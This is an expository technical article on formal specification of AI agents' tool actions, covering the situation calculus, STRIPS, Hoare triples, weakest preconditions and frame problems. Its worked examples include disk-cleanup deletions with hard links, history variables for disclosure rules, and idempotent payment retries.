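# Formal specification of how an AI agent's actions change its environment

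## States, actions and updates: the basic ideas

A formal specification of an action defines, in logic or mathematics, when an agent can perform the action and which states of the environment can follow. Researchers in artificial intelligence began to write such specifications in the 1960s, for robots and planning programs. In the same decade, computer scientists developed closely related ones to prove that programs do what their users intend. Researchers now apply both kinds to AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf by deleting files, sending messages, calling online services or moving objects. Most recent agents choose their actions with a large language model. A software agent's action is usually a tool call, a request to run a named operation with given arguments, such as delete(paper.tex).

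### A disk that is too full

Suppose an agent has to bring the used space on a 100 GB disk below 90 GB. This example is a variant of a task from early research on software robots, or "softbots". The disk now holds 94 GB: a 5 GB file, paper.tex, which has no backup; a 6 GB cache; 4 GB of logs; and 79 GB of other files. For simplicity, the cache and the logs are one file each. The agent can delete a file, compress it, or archive it, which here means copying it to separate storage.

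A state is a description of the environment at one moment. For the disk, it can list only which files exist, how large each one is, and how much space is in use. The specifier chooses how much to include. *StateMirror* (2026) presents a method for catching coding agents' mistaken tool calls before they run. It uses a richer state that includes the file tree, the working directory, the available packages and the code's exported symbols.

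A fluent is a fact or quantity in the state that actions can change. Whether paper.tex exists is a fluent whose value is true or false. The used space is a fluent whose value is a number. The disk's capacity is not a fluent, because none of the three actions can change it.

A precondition is a condition that must hold before an action for its specified effects to be guaranteed, and a postcondition is one that must hold afterwards. For delete(f), where f is any file, the precondition is that f exists. The postcondition is that f no longer exists and that the used space has fallen by the size of f, so a postcondition can compare the new state with the old one. The method in *StateMirror* checks the workspace for the conditions a proposed call relies on and classifies the call as hallucinated if any of them is false, as when the call would delete a file that has already been removed.

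All of this fits into one mathematical object, the transition relation: the set of pairs (state before, state after) that a specification allows for an action. The relation for delete(paper.tex) contains the pair whose first member is the present disk, at 94 GB, and whose second member is the same disk without paper.tex, at 89 GB. For delete, each state before has at most one state after. Compression is different, because nobody knows the compressed size in advance, and the relation pairs one state before with many possible states after. A precondition removes pairs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which treats agents' tools in this way, starts from a relation D(i, s, s′) between a tool's input i, a state s and a next state s′. Adding a precondition Pre gives a new tool with the relation

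    Pre(i, s) ∧ D(i, s, s′)

where ∧ means "and". With the precondition "f exists", no pair for delete(f) begins in a state that lacks f.

### From the situation calculus to STRIPS

The situation calculus is a way of writing facts about change in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "if", "for all" and "there exists". In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. They noted that "the universe is too large for complete description", so we can only give facts about a situation and deduce further facts from them. We express these facts using fluents, which are functions of situations. For example, the fluent raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s.

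Actions enter through the expression result(p, a, s), which denotes the situation that results when p carries out action a, starting in s. One of McCarthy and Hayes's own examples concerns a safe. If in situation s a person has a key, the key fits the safe and the person is at the safe, then the safe is open in the situation that results from opening it with that key. The same pattern gives a specification of deletion by an agent p:

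    exists(f, s) → ¬exists(f, result(p, delete(f), s))
                   ∧ used(result(p, delete(f), s)) = used(s) − size(f, s)

The arrow means "if ... then" and ¬ means "not". If f exists in s, then after the deletion f no longer exists, and the used space has fallen by the size f had in s.

This formula does not imply that the cache still exists afterwards. Inferring that requires another formula, stating that every other file that existed in s also exists in the new situation. Sizes and backups require more formulas. McCarthy and Hayes called the burden of writing such statements the frame problem.

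STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, was a planning program for a robot, and its designers avoided that burden by convention. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, describe a "world model" made up of logical formulas such as AT(B, b), which means "box B is at location b". Each operator (the description of an action) has a precondition, a delete list of formulas to remove from the model, and an add list of formulas to put in. For example, the operator push(k, m, n), for pushing object k from m to n, requires that the robot and the object both be at m. Its delete list contains the two formulas that place them at m, and its add list contains the two that place them at n. All other formulas stay in the model. In an earlier technical note, Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, had explicitly stated the convention of naming only the relations that the operator affects and assuming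 that the rest remain valid.

The deletion of a file looks like this in the STRIPS style (that the action and one of the lists share the word "delete" is an accident):

    delete(f, z, u)
    precondition:  EXISTS(f) ∧ SIZE(f, z) ∧ USED(u)
    delete list:   EXISTS(f), USED(u)
    add list:      USED(u − z)

Like m in push, the extra parameters z and u stand for the old values, so that the operator can delete the old value and compute the new one. For paper.tex, z is 5 and u is 94. The operator removes EXISTS(paper.tex) and USED(94) from the model and adds USED(89), provided that some part of the system does the subtraction.

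The simplicity of STRIPS limits what it can express. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in their teaching slides on knowledge representation that STRIPS keeps a single world state at a time, as a database, and does not represent histories. They add that it cannot reason about actions directly, as the situation calculus can, because actions are not part of the world model. For many tools, a database and a rule for editing it are enough, and the format is still in use. *Contract2Tool* (2026) adapts it to language-model agents, treating each tool as a state transition and trying to learn its preconditions and effects from observable evidence about the tool.

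### Programs as relations between states

In the study of programs, a state at its simplest gives a value to each of the program's variables. Cousot (2026), in *Nonstandard Axiomatic Semantics*, also includes in the state the point that execution has reached. The meaning of a program is a relation between states. Leivant (2026), in *A foundational characterization of Hoare Logic*, gives the standard definition for an assignment, the instruction that stores a new value in one or more variables. The assignment relates an old state to a new one exactly when the named variables have the computed values in the new state and all other variables keep their old values, so the definition includes the frame condition.

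If the variable files holds the set of files on the disk, deletion becomes a simultaneous assignment to two variables:

    files, used := files − {f}, used − size(f)

In 1969, to prove that a plan achieves its goal, McCarthy and Hayes rewrote each action a in the plan as the assignment s := result(p, a, s) and applied existing methods for proving programs correct. Most variables in such a program are stored in the computer's memory, but s stands for the world. In their account, the computer assigns a new value to s by performing the action.

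The usual notation for claims about programs comes from Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. A Hoare triple, which most authors now write {P} S {Q}, means that if P holds before program S starts, then Q holds when S finishes. In terms of the relation, the triple is true if, for every pair whose first state satisfies P, the second state satisfies Q. Here is deletion as a triple:

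    {f ∈ files ∧ files = F ∧ used = U}
      delete(f)
    {files = F − {f} ∧ used = U − size(f)}

The symbol ∈ means "is in". F and U are auxiliary variables, which do not occur in the program and are used only to record the old values so that the postcondition can refer to them.

This is the same update as the one in STRIPS. A program state translates into a world model with one formula EXISTS(g) for each file g in F, one formula SIZE(g, z) for each recorded size, and the formula USED(U). Applying the operator deletes EXISTS(f) and replaces USED(U) with USED(U − z), where z is the size of f. The result is the translation of the state in which files is F − {f} and used is U − size(f). Both notations keep the recorded sizes, including the now unused entry for f. The situation-calculus formula also agrees once statements about what stays the same are added.

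*ToolGate* (2026) adapts Hoare's format for AI agents. It gives each tool t a contract {P} t {Q}, in which P is a condition on a trusted record of the state. Q, however, relates the old state to the result the tool returns. A separate function then computes the new state from a result that has passed the check. This change makes sense for an agent that sees only the tool's reply and has to decide whether to trust it.

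### Working backwards from the goal

The agent with the full disk starts from a goal, used < 90, and needs to know which deletions will reach it. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, supplied the tool for this. The weakest precondition wp(S, R) is the condition on the initial state that is necessary and sufficient for S to finish and to leave a state satisfying R. It is "weakest" because every other condition that guarantees the outcome implies it. For an assignment x := E, the rule is to copy R and write E wherever x occurs. Deletion replaces used by used − size(f), so

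    wp(delete(f), used < 90)  =  used − size(f) < 90

together with the requirement that f exist, if the operation aborts when the file is missing. For the cache the left side of the inequality is 94 − 6 = 88, and deletion succeeds. For the logs it is 94 − 4 = 90, which is not below 90, so deleting the logs alone fails. The condition "used is at most 94 and f has at least 5 GB" also guarantees success, but it is stronger than necessary, since it excludes a disk at 92 GB with a file of 3 GB to delete.

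Substitution works on the text of a condition, so the calculation does not list any states, and the inequality above holds whether the disk has four files or four billion. McCarthy and Hayes had already remarked that an automaton rich enough to represent what a person knows might need 2 to the power 10¹⁰ states, and that it must be described without mentioning those states individually.

Dijkstra said that he had "tightened things up a bit" compared with Hoare, and the difference matters for tools. Hoare's triples describe the result only if the program finishes. If delete hangs forever when the file is missing, the triple {f ∉ files} delete(f) {used < 90} is vacuously true, because there is no final state to contradict it. The weakest precondition excludes this case because it requires the action to finish. It also requires every permitted outcome to be acceptable. If the specification of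 compress(f) guarantees only that the file will not grow, the worst permitted outcome is that nothing shrinks, so wp(compress(f), used < 90) requires disk usage to be below 90 GB already. Compressing the cache from 6 GB to 1 GB would free enough space, but this specification does not guarantee it.

For paper.tex, the calculation gives 94 − 5 = 89, so deleting it meets the goal but destroys the only copy of the paper. The logic is correct, but the postcondition constrains only used space, so its weakest precondition doesn't require the paper to be kept. With the postcondition "used < 90 and paper.tex ∈ files", the substitution adds the requirement that paper.tex be in files − {f}, which rules out f = paper.tex but still permits deleting the cache.

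### Where the two traditions differ

One difference between program logics and the situation calculus is the size of the basic step. Ponomaryov and Soutchanski (2017), in *Progression of Decomposed Local-Effect Action Theories*, observe that the primitive action in program logics is assigning a value to a variable, while in the situation calculus it is something like moving a book to the table. This difference is not much of an obstacle, as the disk example shows. The two traditions can even be combined. Liu, in *A Hoare-Style Proof System for Robot Programs*, gives Hoare-style rules for programs in Golog, a robot-control language based on the situation calculus, and proves the rules sound.

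A deeper difference is how much the specifier knows about the environment. Hoare opens his paper by claiming that all the consequences of executing a program in a given environment can, in principle, be deduced from its text. This is reasonable if the program's author declared every variable and the machine conforms to the axioms, and Hoare stated the second condition explicitly. He listed files and input/output among the matters he had not yet covered, though he expected no great difficulty with them. An agent deals largely with such matters, in an environment it did not build. Fikes and Nilsson accordingly separated the operator, which edits the world model during planning, from the "action routine" that moves the robot. An edit can follow the rules and still not match where the robot ends up, for example if its wheels slip.

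Ponomaryov and Soutchanski describe the starting point of a situation-calculus theory as a set of axioms that represents incomplete knowledge. In the special case of complete knowledge about finitely many individuals with unique names, those axioms can be an ordinary relational database. The disk, as described so far, is such a case, which is why the notations agree so well on it. If the agent knows only that the used space is between 92 and 96 GB, the weakest precondition for deleting the cache is the same inequality as before. But at 96 GB the result would be exactly 90, which is not low enough, so the agent cannot prove that the deletion suffices, even though it does on the actual disk. Unlike a program, which can read its variable, the agent has to look to find out the used space, and McCarthy and Hayes noted, in the case of a walker reading street signs, that looking is itself an action.

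## Deciding what the state describes

A proof about an action can cover only what the state describes. With the fluents chosen for the disk in the previous section, a specifier can write "used < 90" or "paper.tex still exists", but not "a copy of the paper survives somewhere", because the state doesn't include the separate storage used for archiving. Deleting paper.tex after archiving it is therefore the same transition as deleting the only copy, and no proof based on this state can distinguish them.

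A badly chosen state can also lead a valid proof to a false conclusion. The disk contains an example.

### Two names for one file

On Unix-like systems, a file's name is separate from its data, and several names, known as hard links, can refer to the same data. The Open Group's *unlink*, part of the POSIX standard, describes deletion as removing one name and lowering the file's link count, which is the number of names that refer to the data. The system frees the space once the count is 0 and no process has the file open. The Linux manual page, *unlink(2)*, gives the same rule. In a GNU bug report (2021), two names, k and l, refer to one file. The disk-usage program du reports 4 units for the pair, but 8 with an option that counts every name separately.

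Suppose that old/cache is a second name for the 6 GB of data in cache. The disk still holds 94 GB. The earlier proof that deleting cache brings usage to 88 GB is still valid, but deleting cache would leave the real disk at 94 GB.

The state has to change along with the postcondition, because no rule can always compute the new used space from the names, their sizes and the current used space. Suppose two disks each hold three names, a, b and c, with a size of 6 GB each and 12 GB in use altogether. On the first disk, a and b share their data, while on the second, b and c do. Both disks have the same state, but deleting a frees nothing on the first and 6 GB on the second.

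A specifier could write a weaker postcondition, that the used space falls by between 0 and size(f). This is true of both disks but nearly useless to the agent because, as with compression, it guarantees the goal only if usage is already below 90 GB.

The alternative is to add to the state. Let data(n) be the data object that name n refers to. Each object o has a size, a link count and a fluent open(o), which is true if some process has the object open. Writing o for data(n), and a prime for the value after the action:

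    delete(n)
    precondition:   n ∈ names
    postcondition:  names′ = names − {n}
                    links′(o) = links(o) − 1
                    used′ = used − size(o)   if links(o) = 1 and ¬open(o)
                    used′ = used             otherwise

We can now prove that deleting cache fails to reach the goal, because its data has a link count of 2. Deleting both names succeeds if no process has the data open. The first deletion lowers the count to 1, and the second lowers it to 0 and frees 6 GB.

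Once the state includes link counts and open(o), the agent must read link counts and find out which files are open. The specifications of other actions must also be extended, since making a link raises a count, and opening or closing a file changes open(o). If a process has a file open when the file's last name is removed, the system keeps the contents until the file is no longer open. The state therefore has to keep track of data that no longer has a name, and the closing that frees the space may not be an action of the agent.

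Predicting how much space is freed by deleting a whole directory is harder still. Kylheku (2019), in *Re: feature request du/find*, a message to the mailing list for GNU's core utilities, explains that an object with N names in a directory tree lies entirely within that tree only if its link count is also N. A higher count means that it has names elsewhere. If a directory contains both cache and old/cache, which refer to the same 6 GB of data, adding up sizes name by name predicts that deleting the directory frees 12 GB, and counting only the names whose link count is 1 predicts 0. Getting the right answer, 6 GB, requires grouping the names by the data they refer to.

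On some disks, even link counts don't reveal all the data that files share. The manual page *hardlink(1)* describes a program that saves space by replacing copies of a file with hard links or copy-on-write clones. Clones are separate files that share stored data until one of them changes.

### Four obstacles to listing the states

The repaired model still never lists the disk's states. For most environments nobody could, for one or more of four reasons.

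A variable may have infinitely many possible values. In the model, `used` can be any non-negative number, and the text of an email can be any string. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) generate tests of whether tool-using agents follow written manuals, and the state in their model can contain integers, real numbers and strings. They translate this model into formulas and give these to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. In their experiments the solver considers sequences of at most 16 calls, but this bound doesn't limit the values of the variables.

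Objects may also appear without limit. An agent can go on creating files or sending messages, so no fixed set of variables, one per file, covers every state it might reach. A quantifier deals with this:

    ∀n ((n ∈ names ∧ n ≠ cache) → n ∈ names′)

Here ∀n means "for every n". The formula states that every name other than cache survives, however many there are.

In both cases a short formula describes infinitely many states, because the specifier knows beforehand what kind of thing will vary. Such formulas can still be hard to work with, since *Proof-Carrying Contracts* allows conditions that are undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether they hold.

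A longer formula doesn't help when the state leaves out a relevant kind of fact. Two different disks can then have the same state, and every formula about the state has the same truth value on both. That was the problem with a, b and c. Adding a fluent fixes this, but somebody has to think of hard links first.

The method in *StateMirror* tests conditions from a fixed vocabulary of four families: Python modules and symbols, file paths, commands and test targets, and tool arguments. On coding tasks that agents eventually solved, it caught 53.2% of 823 mistaken calls confirmed by experts. The paper attributes this low figure mainly to errors about temporary files and about attributes that exist only while a program runs, which the vocabulary doesn't cover. Among 321 calls that the vocabulary did cover, the method caught 79.1%, so gaps in the vocabulary explain much of the shortfall but not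 all of it. On the main benchmark, which consists of failed runs, most misses came from errors in identifying which conditions a call relied on.

Finally, changes may spread beyond anything the agent's tools can report. Suppose the agent emails a draft to a colleague. The tool reports that the message was sent, but not whether the colleague then forwards it, prints it or reads it aloud. A specifier can add a fluent has_seen(x, draft), but no tool supplies its value. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes a related failure, in which an agent acts outside its monitored tools and changes the world without changing the state. If the state then no longer describes the world correctly, enlarging a tool's transition relation can't fix it. A specifier can restrict what the agent can touch, which is that paper's main answer, or assume something about the people and services out of reach. Any proof then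 depends on that assumption.

### The states chosen in four recent systems

Four systems from 2026 show how differently people make this choice, even for agents that all act through tool calls.

| System | What the state contains | Where its values come from | Something it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolGate* | Typed records, each with a key, a value and a type | Verified tool results and intermediate conclusions | Changes since the last verified result |
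| MANTRA, by Anand and colleagues | Typed variables, such as a yes/no in_stock | A test scenario and the modelled effects of calls | Distinctions that the model's variables leave out, such as quantity |
| *StateMirror* | File tree, working directory, packages and exported symbols | Read-only checks of the live workspace | Values that exist only while a program runs |
| *Proof-Carrying Contracts* | What the tools would report about the matters a contract covers | Readings taken through the tools | Whatever no tool reports |

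The state in *ToolGate* represents "what is currently known", so it describes the agent's information as much as the environment. A record can go out of date between tool calls. The paper lists its largely static test environment as a limitation, and such an environment would rarely expose this problem. *StateMirror* avoids much of it by rechecking the workspace before each call.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* defines a state as a possible observation, meaning what the tools would report at a given instant, whether or not anyone queries them. The state's current share price can therefore change between two readings. A stored quotation stays the same, but it shows only that the service reported that price at that time.

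The MANTRA example comes from a model of hardware purchasing in which in_stock is either true or false and doesn't record a quantity. Assigning a warehouse worker to fetch a monitor leaves in_stock true, so an agent can assign workers to fetch any number of monitors from a shelf that holds one. This does no harm in a test where the agent has to supply a single monitor, but it would be a serious mistake in a model of the warehouse.

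### Recording the past

A transition relation connects one state to the next, regardless of how the first came about. But many rules concern the past, such as a rule that nobody outside a project has ever received a certain document. A history variable records past events in the state, so such a rule becomes a condition on the present state. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* takes history variables from 1991 work by Abadi and Lamport, who used them in proofs that one system correctly implements another.

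In its example, Sent(s) is the set of document–recipient pairs disclosed so far. If no other disclosures happen during the call, sending document d to recipient r has this relation:

    Sent(s) ⊆ Sent(s′) ⊆ Sent(s) ∪ {(d, r)}

Let Sent(s) be the set of pairs (d, r) for which at least part of document d has been sent to recipient r by the time the system reaches state s. A call to send d to r adds at most the pair (d, r), and no pair is ever removed, even if delivery fails. Suppose the rule is that every pair in Sent(s) must belong to a set Allowed. From any state that obeys the rule, the call is guaranteed to preserve it exactly when (d, r) is in Allowed, so earlier messages don't need to be rechecked.

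MANTRA's purchasing model has a variable of this sort, though the paper doesn't use the term. Looking up an item in an old ordering portal sets legacy_checked to true, and creating a purchase order requires it to be true. Because the variable has one value for the whole run rather than one per item, checking the portal for a monitor would also permit an order for a keyboard.

The definition of a history variable should also distinguish what happened from what is still true. Suppose archived(f) becomes true when the agent copies file f to separate storage. If the user edits paper.tex an hour after the agent copies it, archived(paper.tex) is still true, but the latest version has no copy. A condition that protects the user's work must record which version the agent copied, and it also depends on the storage keeping that copy. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* makes the same distinction for hotel bookings.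 "The service reported a confirmed booking at time t" remains true after a cancellation, whereas "the booking is confirmed" does not.

A complete log would grow without limit, which makes even a small state space infinite. Checking a rule usually requires much less. A spending limit requires the total spent so far, the disclosure rule above requires the pairs but not their order, and a limit of five messages an hour requires the times of recent messages.

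### One state per service

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* also describes an agent that manages a small investment portfolio using email, files, a social network, a market-data service, a database of past transactions and a brokerage account. If each of these six services had only 1,000 states, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations. The specifier can avoid describing each combination by using a product state, which is a tuple with one component for each service, and combining six separate descriptions.

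Actions combine in the same way. In a system with payments and bookings, a payment with input i has the relation

    pay(i, s₁, s₁′) ∧ idle(s₂, s₂′)

where s₁ is the state of the payment service and s₂ that of the booking service. The relation idle gives the changes that can happen to bookings while the agent leaves them alone. It seldom says that nothing happens, because a hotel may cancel at any moment. Different services need different versions of it: a log only grows, a metered charge rises at no more than a known rate, and a temporary reservation holds until it expires.

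Two services modeled as separate components may still interact, so *Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires that whatever actually happens during the combined operation be covered by each component's own relations and assumptions. For example, a merchant may charge an earlier payment while the agent is booking a room, provided the idle relation for payments accounts for it. If this condition holds, the proofs about each service carry over to the combination. Otherwise, the specifier has to revise the descriptions or treat the interacting parts as one component.

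Hard links are a case where dividing the state by directory fails. Suppose each directory on the disk has its own component, containing names and sizes. Deleting old/cache from one directory changes no name or size in the other, but it lowers the link count of the shared data, which determines whether deleting cache will free 6 GB or nothing. The link count belongs to neither directory, so it needs its own component.

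Some facts relate several services, for example that a certain payment was for a certain booking. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* handles these by adding a field to the product, here a register that links each order to its confirmation and payment.

### Finer or coarser

A state is too coarse for exact prediction if an action can have different effects in two situations that share it, and too coarse for judging the outcome if the result can be acceptable in one and not the other. The specifier can then split the state or, if only prediction is affected, widen the transition relation to include both results. Widening is safe, since *Proof-Carrying Contracts* lets a relation admit states that never occur, as long as it admits every state that can. But it can leave nothing useful to prove, as with the deletion that frees "between 0 and 6 GB". Splitting makes more provable, but it requires more readings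 and adds facts that other people and programs can change without the agent knowing.

A cautious bound is often sufficient and leaves less to track. The state for the portfolio agent can count each pending order at its maximum cost, so a single number replaces many unknown final prices. On the disk, a fluent sole(n) could be true only when the agent has confirmed that n is the only remaining name for its data and that no process has the data open. This requires one yes/no value per name and no map from names to data. The fluent can't show that deleting both cache and old/cache frees 6 GB, but it is enough to show that deleting one ordinary file frees its space, as long as nobody adds a link or opens the file between the check and the deletion.

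Past failures can also guide the choice of what to include. Before designing its checks, *StateMirror* examined 9,595 mistaken tool calls by coding agents and found that over 85% involved the file system or Python's modules and symbols, so it made those the core of the state. In a benchmark of 2,508 calls, the method caught 1,011 mistakes and raised 64 false alarms. Adding detail to the state by following imports through two further levels of files caught only 8 more mistakes and raised 11 more false alarms.

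For coding agents, that is a good reason to stop at the coarser state, because a missed import typically adds a few steps. Frequency is a worse guide when a single error is permanent, so a specification needs a fluent for backups even if the agent almost never deletes a file that has no backup.

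## Writing down what one action needs and does

After defining the state, the specifier writes a precondition and an effect for each action. An effect can take one of four forms, depending on how fully the state before the action determines the state after it.

### Four forms of effect

The simplest effect is a function, which gives exactly one next state for each state in which the action can run:

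    s′ = f(s)

If the storage is reliable, archiving a file can be described by a function that adds the file to the set of archived files. Functions make plans easy to check because an agent can find the final state of a ten-step plan by applying ten functions in turn.

Many actions do different things in different states. In 1987 Edwin Pednault proposed the Action Description Language (ADL), whose main addition to STRIPS was the conditional effect. His best-known example is a briefcase that carries its contents along when it moves. A STRIPS operator adds and deletes fixed formulas, so the briefcase needs one operator for each possible set of contents. For 20 objects that makes 2²⁰ operators, about a million. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, the manual for a widely used planning language descended from ADL, specify the move with a single operator. In simplified notation, moving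 briefcase B from m to l looks like this:

    move(m, l)
    precondition:  at(B, m) ∧ m ≠ l
    effect:        at(B, l), ¬at(B, m)
                   for every z:  when in(z):  at(z, l), ¬at(z, m)

The clause "when P: E" means that if P is true before the action, E is true after it. If P is false, the action can still run, but without this effect. All the conditions refer to the old state, so there is still only one next state. The earlier specification of deletion with hard links has the same form.

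In Pednault's puzzle, a dictionary and a briefcase with a paycheck inside are at home. The goal is to have the dictionary and the briefcase at the office and the paycheck at home. Working backwards through the move gives

    wp(move(home, office), at(paycheck, home))
        =  at(B, home) ∧ at(paycheck, home) ∧ ¬in(paycheck)

so the plan has to take the paycheck out first.

The language of Ghallab and colleagues allows "or" in preconditions but not in effects. It therefore has no direct way to express that compression leaves a file at 1 GB or at 2 GB. That takes a transition relation R(s, s′). For compress(f), where f is the only name for its data:

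    0 < size′(f) ≤ size(f)  ∧  used′ = used − size(f) + size′(f)

Functions and conditional effects are special cases of relations. Lifschitz and Ren similarly say that a description of actions in an action language represents a transition system, which Pednault called a "state-transition model".

Unlike a relation, a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state, and these probabilities add up to 1. If compression has shrunk the cache below 2 GB in nine out of ten past runs, the agent can weigh that chance against the harm of losing the cache. Predictors learned from data often express effects in this form.

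### When every outcome has to be good

Whether a guarantee must cover every allowed outcome depends on who or what picks the outcome. If the agent picks, as when it may send a copy to any of three storage services, one good outcome is enough. If the file's contents, a server or another person decides, a guarantee of Q has to cover them all:

    ∀s′ (R(s, s′) → Q(s′))

An agent has more plans available if it can look at the result of one action before choosing the next. Suppose the disk holds 94 GB and the agent compresses the 6 GB cache to c GB, so that the disk holds 88 + c. If c is less than 2, the agent stops. Otherwise it deletes the compressed cache and reaches 88 GB. This plan gets below 90 GB for every value of c that the relation allows, although compression alone does not guarantee this. The guarantee still covers every outcome, but the agent's next step can depend on which outcome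 occurs.

A specification that uses probabilities can require a likely good result instead of a guaranteed one, for example with a 99.9% chance. This is reasonable when the failure rate is stable and the agent can repair a failure. It is a poor standard for permanent harm, because small risks accumulate. If each call has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying something, the chance of at least one loss over 1,000 calls is about 63%. A failure rate measured in ordinary use is also weak evidence of how often the action will fail when somebody is trying to make it fail.

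### What a false precondition means

Suppose the precondition of delete(f) is that f exists, and the agent calls delete(old.log) when there is no such file. The precondition doesn't settle what happens next. Specifiers use three conventions, which correspond to three relations. Here D(s, s′) is the action's normal effect:

    the call is refused:         Pre(s) ∧ D(s, s′)
    it fails without a change:   (Pre(s) ∧ D(s, s′)) ∨ (¬Pre(s) ∧ s′ = s)
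    anything may happen:         Pre(s) → D(s, s′)

The briefcase example uses two of these conventions. Moving the briefcase to the place where it already is is illegal, so no transition exists. Putting an object into the briefcase when the two are in different places is legal but has no effect. Hoare's triples follow the third convention, since {P} S {Q} does not constrain runs that start with P false.

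The choice affects what can be proved about whether paper.tex survives the mistaken call. If the call fails without a change, the file survives. If anything may happen, nobody can prove that it survives. If the tool refuses the call, the relation contains no next state, so the claim "paper.tex exists in every next state" is vacuously true.

Refusal is a natural convention for a planning program, which never proposes an illegal action. A language-model agent may still make an illegal call, and the service has to respond to it. So either something in front of the tool must block illegal calls, or the specification must include the service's response as an outcome.

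### A model that allows no outcome

A mistake in the specification can produce the same kind of empty truth for a call that really does run. Suppose that, for deleting the last name of a data object o, a specifier writes two separate rules:

    links(o) = 1  →  used′ = used − size(o)
    open(o)       →  used′ = used

Each rule looks right on its own, but they conflict when paper.tex has only one name and is open in an editor. Together they require the used space to fall by 5 GB and to stay the same. No state satisfies both requirements, so the relation has no next state. A checker that tests whether every allowed next state still contains paper.tex will find no counterexample, because there are none of these states, and will approve the deletion of the only copy.

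The remedy is to prove a second condition alongside the safety condition:

    ∀s (Pre(s) → ∃s′ R(s, s′))

Here ∃s′ means "there is an s′". The formula requires at least one next state for every state that meets the precondition. A weaker test, finding a single pair that satisfies the specification, would miss this mistake because the rules work for closed files. Even the stronger condition shows only that the model allows some next state, and the real one might not be among those it allows.

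A similar problem arises when testing agents. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 open-weight models both on reaching a goal and on respecting constraints along the way, such as never touching a protected file. One small model scored perfectly on the constraints but completed none of the 24 basic tasks. The constraints forbid certain actions, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them.

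### Preconditions that nobody can finish

A precondition that leads to no contradiction may still be incomplete. Deleting a file requires that the file exist, that the agent have permission, that the disk not be read-only, that a network drive still be connected, and so on. McCarthy discusses this difficulty as the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980), using the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However many conditions a rule contains, somebody can think of another. McCarthy imagines a listener who rejects the solution to a river-crossing puzzle because the boat might leak and, once that is settled, suggests that a sea monster might swallow it.

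McCarthy's reply is a default assumption: a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. He treats the "something" as an object that formulas can mention. In his axioms for a world of toy blocks, moving block x onto block y succeeds if there is no z for which prevents(z, move(x, y), s) is true. Further axioms list known obstacles, for example that x or y has something on top of it. A rule he calls circumscription then lets a program conjecture that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. To circumscribe a predicate P in a collection of facts A, one assumes every formula of the form

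    (A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

where A(Φ) is A with Φ written in place of P. In words: if Φ meets every requirement that the facts place on P, and P is true of everything that Φ is true of, then P is true of nothing else.

Here is how it works for deletion. Let the only fact about obstacles be that a lock on a file prevents its deletion:

    locked(f, s) → prevents(LOCK, delete(f), s)

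We can choose a Φ that is true only when its three arguments are LOCK, the deletion of a file, and a situation in which that file is locked. This Φ meets the requirement, and the same fact guarantees that everything it covers is an obstacle. Circumscription then implies that locks are the only obstacles, so the agent may conclude that it can delete an unlocked cache. If we add the fact that a read-only disk also prevents deletion, Φ no longer meets all the requirements and the conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary logic, by contrast, new premises cannot invalidate an old proof.

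McCarthy says the result is a conjecture, correct only if we took all the relevant facts into account. A guarantee based on it therefore has to be worded "the deletion succeeds if nothing unlisted prevents it". He also considers replacing defaults with probabilities but rejects the idea, partly because people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of sea monsters, let alone how likely they are. This argument is persuasive for a river-crossing puzzle but less so for a tool with a log of a million calls. The tool's provider can count failures without identifying their causes, though the count won't cover causes that first appear later.

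Another reply is to list results instead of causes:

    (reply = ok ∧ D(s, s′))  ∨  (reply = error ∧ s′ = s)

This specification has only two outcomes, however many things can stop a deletion. The agent can therefore no longer prove in advance that the file will be deleted, only that it will find out whether it was. The specification also assumes that an error means nothing changed, but a server can report an internal error after carrying out a request.

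The agent can also check at run time, either before the call, which finds only the obstacles that somebody anticipated, or afterwards, which also catches unexpected ones. For example, if a file still exists after the agent tries to delete it, the deletion failed, whatever the reason. Checking afterwards requires a tool that shows the result, and it comes too late if the failed action has already done harm.

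### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent tries to pay an invoice and the call times out without returning "ok" or "error". The service may have charged the customer and its reply may have been lost, or it may never have received the request. If n is the number of charges for this invoice, the possible states are n = 1 (paid) and n = 0 (unpaid).

A plain retry that succeeds adds 1 to n, so the possible states become "paid twice" and "paid once". The weakest precondition for ending with exactly one charge is n + 1 = 1, which simplifies to n = 0, and the agent doesn't know whether that is true.

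Many payment services therefore accept a request identifier, or idempotency key. The service keeps a set K of the keys it has processed, and payment becomes a conditional effect:

    pay(k):   when k ∉ K:   n′ = n + 1,  K′ = K ∪ {k}
              when k ∈ K:   no change; the service repeats its first answer

After the timeout, either n = 0 and k is not in K, or n = 1 and k is in K. If the agent sends the request again with the same key and the retry succeeds, both states lead to n = 1, so the payment is made exactly once even though the agent never finds out which state it was in.

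Li (2026) shows in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking the list of charges before retrying may not work as well, because there is a third possibility: the first request is still on its way and will take effect later.

| What happened to the first request | Plain retry | Check, then retry if unpaid | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service never carried it out | Paid once | Paid once | Paid once |
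| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | Paid twice | Paid once | Paid once |
| It is still on its way | Paid twice | Paid twice, if the check comes too early | Paid once |

Li proves that no policy based on checking alone can avoid this unless the time a request spends in transit has a known limit. Suppose a policy always completes the payment within time T when the service never carried out the first request. It must then send a second request by time T. Now suppose instead that the first request is still in transit and will take effect later than T + λ, where λ is the delay before a charge appears in the records. Until time T, the agent sees the same thing in both cases, so it sends the second request here too, and the customer pays twice. If a limit Δ is known, the agent can wait until Δ + λ has passed, check, and then decide whether to send another request.

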